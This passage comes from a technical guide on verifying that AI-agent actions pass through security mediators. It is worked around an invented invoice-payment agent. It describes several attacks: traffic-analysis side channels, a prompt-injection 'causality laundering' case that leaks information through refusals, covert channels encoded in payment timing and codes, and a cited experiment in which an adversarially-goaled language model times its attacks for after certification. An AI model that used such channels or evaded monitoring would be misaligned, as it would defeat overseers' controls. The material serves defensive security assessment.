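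The projection for 17 models is that an observer could pick out between 5% and 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. This is extrapolated from a test in which the topic was much more common, and real traffic is noisier.

An agent's encrypted traffic can reveal what kind of task it is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analyzing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was right 66.5% of the time if the agents communicated directly and 78% if a central planner coordinated them.

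The classifier's task was easier than a real observer's would be, because it chose from a known list of ten tasks and all the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on teams organized one way and tested it on teams organized the other way, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A related study, *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), shows that traffic between a user and an agent can reveal which agent it is, and from that the user's likely occupation, such as doctor if the agent diagnoses diseases.

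Providers can hide some of this information, but doing so has drawbacks. McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways of hiding it on GPT-4o mini, which was more resistant to their attack than most models.

| Method | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
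| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most of the other models tested, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or think random text probably makes the current attack impractical, but they don't rule out better attacks. OpenAI and Microsoft added such text to their streamed replies after the disclosure, and SecurityWeek reports that Mistral added a parameter with a similar effect. All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

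The invoice company has an option with less overhead. Nobody watches its agent's replies as they are generated, so the harness can request each reply whole instead of streaming it. This removes the series of small packets and leaves only the total size and delay. The harness loses little by waiting, because it needs the complete tool call before it can run it. The claim should still declare that a network observer may be able to infer what kind of work the agent is doing.

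Timing can also reveal what is in a shared cache, since a reply starts sooner when the provider reuses earlier computation. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) measured response times at 17 providers and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. OpenAI had this problem in one of its services and fixed it before the study appeared.

*Mirage* (2026) describes a defense that delays fast replies until they look like slow ones. It uses a delay that 97% of uncached replies would meet, because the slowest replies would still differ if it used the average time. Holding back only the first token is also unsafe, because the server keeps generating text in the meantime. To spare ordinary customers, the defense delays only replies to requests that look like part of an attack, so its protection depends on recognizing attacks correctly.

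### What a refusal gives away

A mediator creates a channel whenever it refuses a request. If a request to read a file fails with "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists. *Causality Laundering* describes an attack in which a malicious instruction makes an agent try to read a Linux system's password file. The mediator refuses, and the agent then sends an email saying that the file exists. An ordinary data-flow check finds nothing wrong, because no data from the file reached the agent.

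The paper's mediator, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls, their results and the individual fields in those results. It also adds each refusal to the graph and links that refusal to the next tool call. ARM can't determine whether the refusal influenced that call, so it treats the call as influenced and refuses it.

The evaluation uses three hand-built scenarios. The first is the password file. In the second, text from an untrusted email passes through a formatting tool before the agent sends it on. In the third, a contact record contains a trusted name and an untrusted email address. A simpler mediator that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session let all three attacks through. ARM stopped all three, and each decision took less than a millisecond.

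The scenarios show that the graph records connections that the simpler mediator misses. They don't show how well ARM would work in practice, since they used no language model and nobody measured false alarms. False alarms could be common, because agents often do something harmless after a refusal. ARM also links a refusal only to the next call, so it can miss an agent that waits.

Read literally, the published algorithm could also let one refusal block the rest of the session. When ARM refuses the call that follows a refusal, it records a new refusal and links it to the next call. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* warned of the same outcome for monitors that treat a blocked attempt as a permanent violation.

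A simpler measure is to put less information in each refusal. If the gateway can return eight answers, such as an approval and seven reasons for refusing, each answer carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it returns only "allowed" or "refused", the limit is one bit. But thirteen bits are enough to identify one amount among 8,192, so an agent that could make unlimited requests could still work out the €5,000 ceiling exactly. A limit of five refusals a day, after which a person has to restart the agent, would keep the leak small.

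Zhu and Wang also recommend giving the model vague error messages and limiting the rate of requests. But vague messages make honest mistakes harder to fix. An agent that learns only that the gateway refused its payment can't correct a mistyped invoice number, so a clerk has to read the full reason in the gateway's log and correct the number.

### How much the payments themselves can carry

Allowed payments can carry information too, and here the company can calculate a limit. Say the agent makes 20 permitted payments a day. For each one it chooses one of 8 category codes and one of 60 minutes in a given hour, and everything else about the payment is fixed. That leaves 8 × 60 = 480 possibilities per payment and 480²⁰ for the day. The most information that a day's payments can carry is therefore

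> 20 × log₂(8 × 60) = 20 × 8.907 ≈ 178 bits.

The calculation counts every day an observer could distinguish, so it holds for any encoding the sender uses. The real amount would probably be lower, because the agent needs some category codes for their proper purpose and an observer may learn only the date of a payment.

The risk from leaking 178 bits a day depends on the secret. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so one day's payments could leak three card numbers. Leaking a 100-kilobyte contract would take about twelve years. The company can therefore largely ignore this channel for documents, but not for passwords, keys or card numbers.

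The limit also depends on listing every free choice. If the agent could write a ten-character payment reference in capital letters and digits, the reference would add 20 × 10 × log₂ 36 ≈ 1,034 bits a day, almost six times as much as the code and the minute together.

One way to apply Lampson's remedy is to take the choice of payment timing and category code away from the agent. The gateway can release payments on a fixed schedule and fill in the code itself.

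| Rule at the gateway | Choices per payment | Limit per day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 178 bits | None |
| Set the code from the supplier record | 60 | 118 bits | Wrong codes for suppliers that sell several kinds of goods |
| Release payments every quarter of an hour | 32 | 100 bits | Delays of up to 15 minutes |
| Release payments at the end of the hour | 8 | 60 bits | Delays of up to an hour |
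| Set the code and release at the end of the hour | 1 | 0 bits | Both wrong codes and delays of up to an hour |

As with any held payment, the gateway has to check the supplier record again at release. Staff will also want a way to send urgent payments immediately. If the agent can mark a payment as urgent, that choice adds one bit per payment, or 20 bits a day, so the clerk should decide which payments are urgent instead.

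The company should fix the payment reference field first. The gateway can generate it from the invoice number, which removes the largest channel and probably inconveniences nobody. An hourly release is also reasonable for a company that pays its invoices within 30 days.

The zero in the last row assumes that the agent makes all 20 payments. If the agent can choose whether to pay each of the 20 invoices, those choices can carry up to 20 bits a day. The company can't hide a withheld payment by sending a fake one, the way a network hides silence by sending fake packets. It could remove these bits only by paying every approved invoice automatically. If it leaves the decision to the agent, it should declare the 20 bits as a residual.

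## Testing coverage and writing up the result

The invoice company now has an inventory of crossings, several mediators and a list of residuals, but much of this rests on reasoning about how the system should behave. Before the company signs a claim, someone has to try each crossing and look for routes that the inventory missed. Researchers had the same problem with Linux in the early 2000s, and they needed both tests on a running system and a search of the code to solve it.

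### How researchers found missing checks in Linux

Linux developers were adding Linux Security Modules, a framework of hooks inside the kernel where a security module can allow or refuse an operation. Putting a hook next to the operation narrows the gap between check and use. But developers can then no longer rely on the short list of entry points that system calls provide, because almost any kernel function might access a protected file. The developers placed the hooks by hand and could easily miss one.

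Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, looked for missing hooks by running a modified kernel that logged each access to important data and the checks that applied to it. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so if an operation was checked on one route but not on another, the difference was probably a mistake. This exposed a missing hook in `setgroups16`, an old form of the call that changes a process's groups, although the current form had one. The standard library no longer offered the old call, so the researchers wrote an assembly program to show that it still worked.

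They also found that the kernel checked ordinary reads of a file but not reads through a memory mapping, which lets a program treat the file as part of its own memory. A program could therefore keep reading a mapped file after losing permission. The developers patched the other gaps, but for this one they made a rule that a file needing a check on every read must not be mapped.

Runtime tests check only what the test programs exercise, and one standard benchmark ran about 20% of the kernel's code. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) analyzes the source code instead. The tool reported every route by which an unchecked object could reach a function that required a checked one. It produced 524 reports, most of them false alarms. One report led to a real flaw in file locking: the kernel checked a file, then looked it up again before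 locking it, so a second thread could substitute another file between the two lookups. Well-behaved test programs don't do that, so running them would probably never have exposed the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguished complete mediation, in which some hook runs before each operation, from complete authorization, in which the hooks check everything the operation requires. For the invoice agent, a gateway that checked the payee but not the amount would provide complete mediation without complete authorization.

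### The test procedure

The company can test its own claim in six steps:

1. Freeze the list of crossings, together with the versions of the container image, harness, tools, protocol and policy. Write down the expected decision for every test.
2. Send one allowed and one forbidden request through each crossing.
3. Turn off each mediator in turn, repeat the allowed requests that depend on it, and confirm that they stop.
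4. Search the code, configuration and credentials for routes that are not on the list, and try each one.
5. Compare the mediators' records with those of the destinations, as in the September reconciliation.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to anything frozen in step 1.

The person who writes the expected decisions should not be the one who built the mediator. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a runtime for governed agents, calls for a buyer to agree on independent expected decisions and failure limits before a trial begins. Any unexplained bypass then halts the rollout until someone has investigated it.

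The two requests in step 2, such as payments of €5,000 and €5,001, should differ only in the field that the rule concerns. Testing only a forbidden request gives weak evidence, because a broken connection would also stop it. For the forbidden request, the tester should confirm that the mediator recorded a refusal for the expected reason and that nothing reached the destination. The allowed request should leave a record at both the mediator and the destination.

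A script should send these requests, because a model might decline to make them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, shows how hard the results can be to interpret when the requests are left to the agents. An error in the test script put a gate in front of conditions that should have run without one, so no forbidden request could reach its destination, and the count of zero did not show what the agents would do without the gate. The study therefore counts the requests that the gate denied separately from those that got through. It also gives its denominator as 90 valid steps, because 30 of the 120 logs came from invalid runs.

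If a payment still succeeds when the gateway is off, either it took another route or the harness allows payments when the gateway doesn't respond. The tester should also try making the gateway respond too slowly and giving it an unreadable policy file, because software may handle these failures differently from a stopped process. These tests should be run in a copy of the system that uses the payments service's test mode. They don't suit a restriction such as a read-only folder, which the tester should check by trying to write to the folder.

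Turning off a mediator shows that requests pass through it, but not that it examines them. A gateway that forwards every message without examining it would also stop all traffic when turned off. Sending a forbidden request tests for this, because such a gateway would let it through.

The tests may be too weak to detect a broken rule. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) checks for this by introducing faults into the logic that combines policies and seeing whether the tests detect them. The invoice company could remove the €5,000 ceiling from a test copy of the gateway and rerun the tests. If they all still passed, that would show that none of them checks the ceiling.

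### Searching for routes nobody listed

Part of the search in step 4 can run automatically. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, includes a check that scans the agent's configuration files. The check fails if the agent has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with those behind the gateway. It finds a shell tool that someone left enabled, but not a route that a program creates while it runs. The company should also search for copies of credentials, addresses of the payments service, and code that starts other programs.

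Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a precise standard for judging what turns up. An action is closed if, for every available path π,

> π can produce the same effect as the action ⇒ the authorization procedure governs π, or the system denies π.

One ungoverned path is enough to fail the test, so the payment action isn't closed while the agent can write to the overnight folder, however well the gateway checks payment calls. Li and colleagues promise prevention only for closed actions. For other supported actions in isolated channels, their system validates the effect afterwards. It rejects unsupported channels.

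Trying to reach a service without going through the broker gives useful but limited evidence. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, reports tests of this kind. The service rejected a caller that lacked the broker's credential and refused a connection from a client without a certificate. But the test program had the credential, so the results don't show that an agent could never obtain it. They also don't cover every program that can change the service.

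For the invented invoice company, assume that it has adopted most of the earlier recommendations. The gateway now handles both payments and model requests, a proxy limits all other traffic, and hooks in the harness check local actions. A fixed `reconcile(month)` operation has replaced the open shell. The tests might give these results:

| Crossing | Allowed request | Forbidden request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
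| Model request | Approved model and settings | A hosted tool other than search | As expected |
| Model response | A payment call from the provider | A payment call inserted by a caller | As expected |
| File tool | Read invoice 4471 | Write to the overnight folder | As expected |
| Shell command | `reconcile(2026-10)` | `sh reconcile.sh` | As expected |
| Child process's network connection | Connect to the gateway | Connect to an outside server | As expected |
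| MCP tool call | Pay a test supplier €5,000 | Pay the same supplier €5,001 | As expected |
| Other MCP request | Read a supplier's terms | Change an account through `tasks/update` | Gateway forwarded both unexamined; the payments service rejected the change |
| Provider-hosted search | Search for public information | Search for a planted confidential phrase | Both ran; the company received the queries afterwards |
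| Memory write | Save a note with its source | Save a note without a source | As expected |
| Memory read | Read an invoice note | Read a note from the personnel agent | As expected |
| Sub-agent start | Give it the file tool | Give it a direct payments address | As expected |
| Human approval | Approval from the finance manager | Approval from the clerk who made the request | As expected |

The mediators therefore check ten of the twelve kinds of crossing before anything takes effect. The payments service's rejection of the changed account is reassuring, but the company's gateway didn't make that decision. Toyoda and colleagues likewise count actions that something else prevents separately from actions that the policy checks.

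### How Governed MCP revised its count

*Governed MCP* shows how much a coverage figure can change when someone rebuilds the evidence for it. The system puts a gateway in the kernel of an experimental operating system. Its first version claimed 123 paths from agents to the system, all of them mediated. The July 2026 revision withdrew that claim and reported a new count of 59:

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No decision needed | Open |
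|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Of the ten paths judged to need no decision, five only read descriptive information and five touch no protected resource. The six open paths do reach resources. The paper names them (`put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`) and defers their checks to a later release.

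One can summarize the table with at least two percentages:

> Mediated share of all paths: 43 / 59 ≈ 73%
>
> Mediated share of paths that need a decision: 43 / (59 − 10) = 43 / 49 ≈ 88%

Both figures are correct, but the first understates the protection if the ten exemptions are sound, and the second assumes that they are. A path that only lists names may be safe to exempt from a claim about changing data but not from one about protecting secrets. Reclassifying the six open paths as exempt would raise the second figure to 100% without adding any checks. Readers therefore need the denominator, a list of the exempted paths and the reason for each exemption.

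Coverage also depends on the group being measured. Among paths that need a decision, coverage is complete for sandboxed functions and MCP tools (35 of 35) but only 57% for system calls (8 of 14). The revised paper limits its claim of complete mediation to the first two groups. Its abstract is slightly looser because it describes all 18 functions as mediated, although three receive no decision.

The unit of counting can also change the result. All 20 MCP tools pass through the same gateway, so someone might reasonably count them as one path, which would give 24 out of 30, or 80%. The invoice company's figure is even more sensitive to this choice. It is 10 out of 12, or 83%, but the row for other MCP requests covers the 16 methods and messages in the earlier protocol table. Counting each of them separately would give 10 out of 27, or 37%, for the same system. A list of the uncovered crossings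 is more informative than either percentage.

The evidence behind the count also has limits. The researcher ran the counting program in a single session of the operating system. For the 20 MCP tools, the program asked the gateway for a decision on each call without running the tool. This dry run shows that the gateway can judge the call, but not that every real call must go through it. The claim that every real call must do so depends on an argument from the code, which makes the ungated function unavailable to sandboxed agents. A separate set of tests sent calls through the MCP interface and compared the results with the gateway's counters.

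The paper states that its argument covers ordinary synchronous calls from the sandbox and assumes that the sandbox is sound. It excludes flaws in the kernel, timing channels, and changes to the meaning of a call's argument between the check and the action when several operations run at once.

### Full coverage with wrong decisions

The gateway in *Governed MCP* also makes mistakes on calls that it does check. Its tests used 101 tool calls, of which the author had labeled 37 dangerous and 64 harmless. The gateway allowed 7 of the dangerous calls (19%) and refused 9 of the harmless ones (14%).

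In one case, the gateway allowed a dangerous shell command that renamed every file in a website's folder, which hid them. The command looked like routine tidying, and the model that judges calls for the gateway rated it safe. It would have taken the website down even though coverage was complete for that call.

The labels come from the system's author and the sample is small, so 19% is not an estimate of how the gateway would perform elsewhere. But more coverage could not have stopped those seven calls. In a *KedgeFlow* test, a deliberately permissive policy also let a harmful operation through with valid authority. The company should report how many crossings have a check separately from how often the checks reach the right decision.

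### What zero bypasses in 300 runs supports

Suppose the company also hires testers, who give the agent 300 varied tasks containing malicious instructions. No payment avoids the gateway. If the true chance of a bypass in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of observing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

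When a test finds no bypasses, a common shortcut called the rule of three estimates the upper bound on the bypass rate by dividing 3 by the number of runs. For 300 runs, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than about 1%, a test of this size would have found at least one bypass at least 95% of the time. The result is compatible with a rate of zero, but also with one of 0.5%. At 20 payments a day, a rate of 1% would mean about six bypasses in a 30-day month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no bypasses.

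The runs have to be independent. Sending one scripted request through the same gateway 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. Uchibeke handles this carefully in *APort Vault* (2026). People attacked a payment agent in a public contest, and Uchibeke replayed their messages against 14 models, with and without an authorization check in front of the payment tool. At the three levels that restricted payments to approved recipients, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 trials without the check and none in 69,297 trials with it.

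Uchibeke reports an upper bound of 3/790, or 0.38%, because the 69,297 trials came from only 790 contest sessions, replayed many times. Treating each trial as independent would give 0.0043%, a bound nearly 90 times smaller. Without the check, a single session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, so the 76,842 trials weren't separate chances to discover a weakness.

The zero didn't come from refusing everything, because 25,370 trials behind the check included a successful payment. But Uchibeke helped introduce the specification under test, and the trials used a local copy of the checking software. At one level the copy was stricter than the published policy, so the zero at that level isn't by itself evidence about the published version. The invoice company should test the software and policy it will run.

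### An adversary who adapts

The 1% bound applies to future runs that resemble the test runs, but an attacker doesn't have to choose from the same mix of tasks. If none of the 300 tasks involved an old credential in a backup file, the test provides almost no evidence about an attacker who finds that credential and can then succeed every time.

An attacker can also wait until testing ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyzes one who behaves exactly like an unattacked system until it passes, then becomes active. Suppose certification permits *H* further runs that nobody inspects. Let *v* be the chance of a violation in each run when the attacker is active, *p* the chance without an attack, and 1 − γ the minimum chance that an unattacked system passes. The attacker can then cause an expected number of extra violations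 of at least

> *H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ).

Suppose an attacker waits until the test is over, then attacks each of the 600 payments in the following month with a 50% chance of success. If the system has a 95% chance of passing the test and no violations occur if it fails, the expected number of violations is 600 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 285. A stricter or longer test doesn't lower this number if a clean system is still as likely to pass, because there is no attack to detect during the test.

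The result assumes that the attacker knows when the system has passed, keeps access afterwards, and faces no further inspection. Singh found that the attacker may not need to know the exact moment. A language model with an adversarial goal received unreliable hints about whether an assessment was still in progress. It estimated the probability that certification had happened at 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards, and used these estimates to time its attacks.

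Continued monitoring can reduce violations if someone can withdraw the certificate. In one of Singh's experiments, a live monitor that could do so reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker could observe the monitor's rule and current score. Withdrawing permission also reduced the number of tasks the system completed. The drop in violations is a reason for the invoice company to keep reconciling payments after the tests and to give the claim an end date.

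Closing a route, for example by keeping the payments credential only in the gateway, is better evidence that an adaptive attacker can't use it than a count of the testers' failed attempts. This evidence still depends on the inventory and the assumptions, but not on the attacker behaving as the testers did.

### A complete claim for the invoice agent

With the test results in hand, the company can fill in the template from earlier:

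> The protected resources are the company's money and its confidential supplier data. This claim covers the invoice agent and its sub-agents in the production container from 2 to 30 November 2026, using inventory version 7 and policy version 12.
>
> The inventory lists twelve kinds of crossing. The company's mediators check ten before they take effect: model requests, model responses, file operations, shell commands, child processes' network connections, MCP tool calls, memory writes, memory reads, sub-agent starts and human approvals. For payments, the gateway can read the payee, account, amount, invoice number, supplier-record version and its own ledger. The inventory gives the readable fields for the other crossings.
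>
> The mediators do not check the other two. Provider-hosted search runs before the company receives the query, so the company only records it afterwards. The gateway forwards MCP requests other than tool calls without examining them.
>
> The claim assumes that:
>
> - only the gateway holds a payments credential (security team, searched 30 October);
> - the container can reach other systems only through the proxy and the gateway (network team, tested 30 October);
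> - every mediator refuses requests when it fails (security team, tested 30 October);
> - the agent cannot alter the harness, policy, ledger or overnight folder (security team, tested 30 October);
> - the payments service creates or changes a payment only in response to a tool call (payments firm, confirmed in writing and tested for `tasks/update` only);
> - the payments service checks the supplier-record version and makes the payment in one operation (payments firm, not tested).
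>
> The residuals are:
>
> - Supplier data can reach the model provider and, through search queries, outside websites.
> - Text from searches and unexamined MCP requests can influence the agent.
> - The company cannot observe the model's withheld reasoning or what it learned in training.
> - A network observer may infer what kind of work the agent does from the size and timing of its traffic.
> - The agent's choice of which of 20 daily invoices to pay can carry up to 20 bits a day. The gateway sets the payment reference, category code and release time.
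>
> The claim expires on 30 November, or earlier if anyone changes the container image, harness, tools, protocol version, policy, network rules or credentials, or if the provider changes its hosted tools. The company will suspend the claim if a payment has no matching receipt and nobody can explain it within one working day.
>
> The claim concerns whether a check happens before each listed access. It does not guarantee that the policy is right or that an invoice is genuine.

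The claim is much stronger for payments than for supplier data. Every known route to a payment either goes through the gateway or depends on a stated assumption about the payments service. Supplier data can still leave the company through search unless the company turns search off.

The unexamined MCP requests would be easier to fix, because the gateway could refuse the methods that the agent doesn't need and check the rest. Until it does, the company, which tested only one of the other methods, is relying on the payments firm's word for most of them.

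### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask the same questions about any claim of complete mediation. The second column lists answers that should prompt further investigation.

| Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What is the protected resource, and who drew up the list of routes to it? | "The mediator's developers took the list from its log." |
| What counts as one crossing, and which ones did someone exempt? | A percentage without a denominator |
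| What can the mediator read at each crossing? | "It sees all traffic," when the traffic is encrypted |
| Which allowed and forbidden requests did someone send through each crossing? | Only forbidden requests, or only requests that a model chose to make |
| What happened when someone turned off the mediator? | "We can't turn it off," or some requests continued |
| Do the destination's own records match the mediator's? | The agent's operator supplied both sets |
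| Who is responsible for each assumption, and who tested it? | "The platform takes care of that." |
| Did the tests use the production version and policy? | A demonstration setup, or a copy with stricter rules |
| How many of the test runs were independent? | A large total produced by repeating a few attacks |
| Could the attackers study the system and change their approach? | A fixed list of known attacks |
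| How often does the mediator make the wrong decision? | The coverage figure again |
| What is the worst thing someone could do through the residuals? | "There are no residuals." |
| Which changes end the claim, and who watches for them? | A certificate with no end date |
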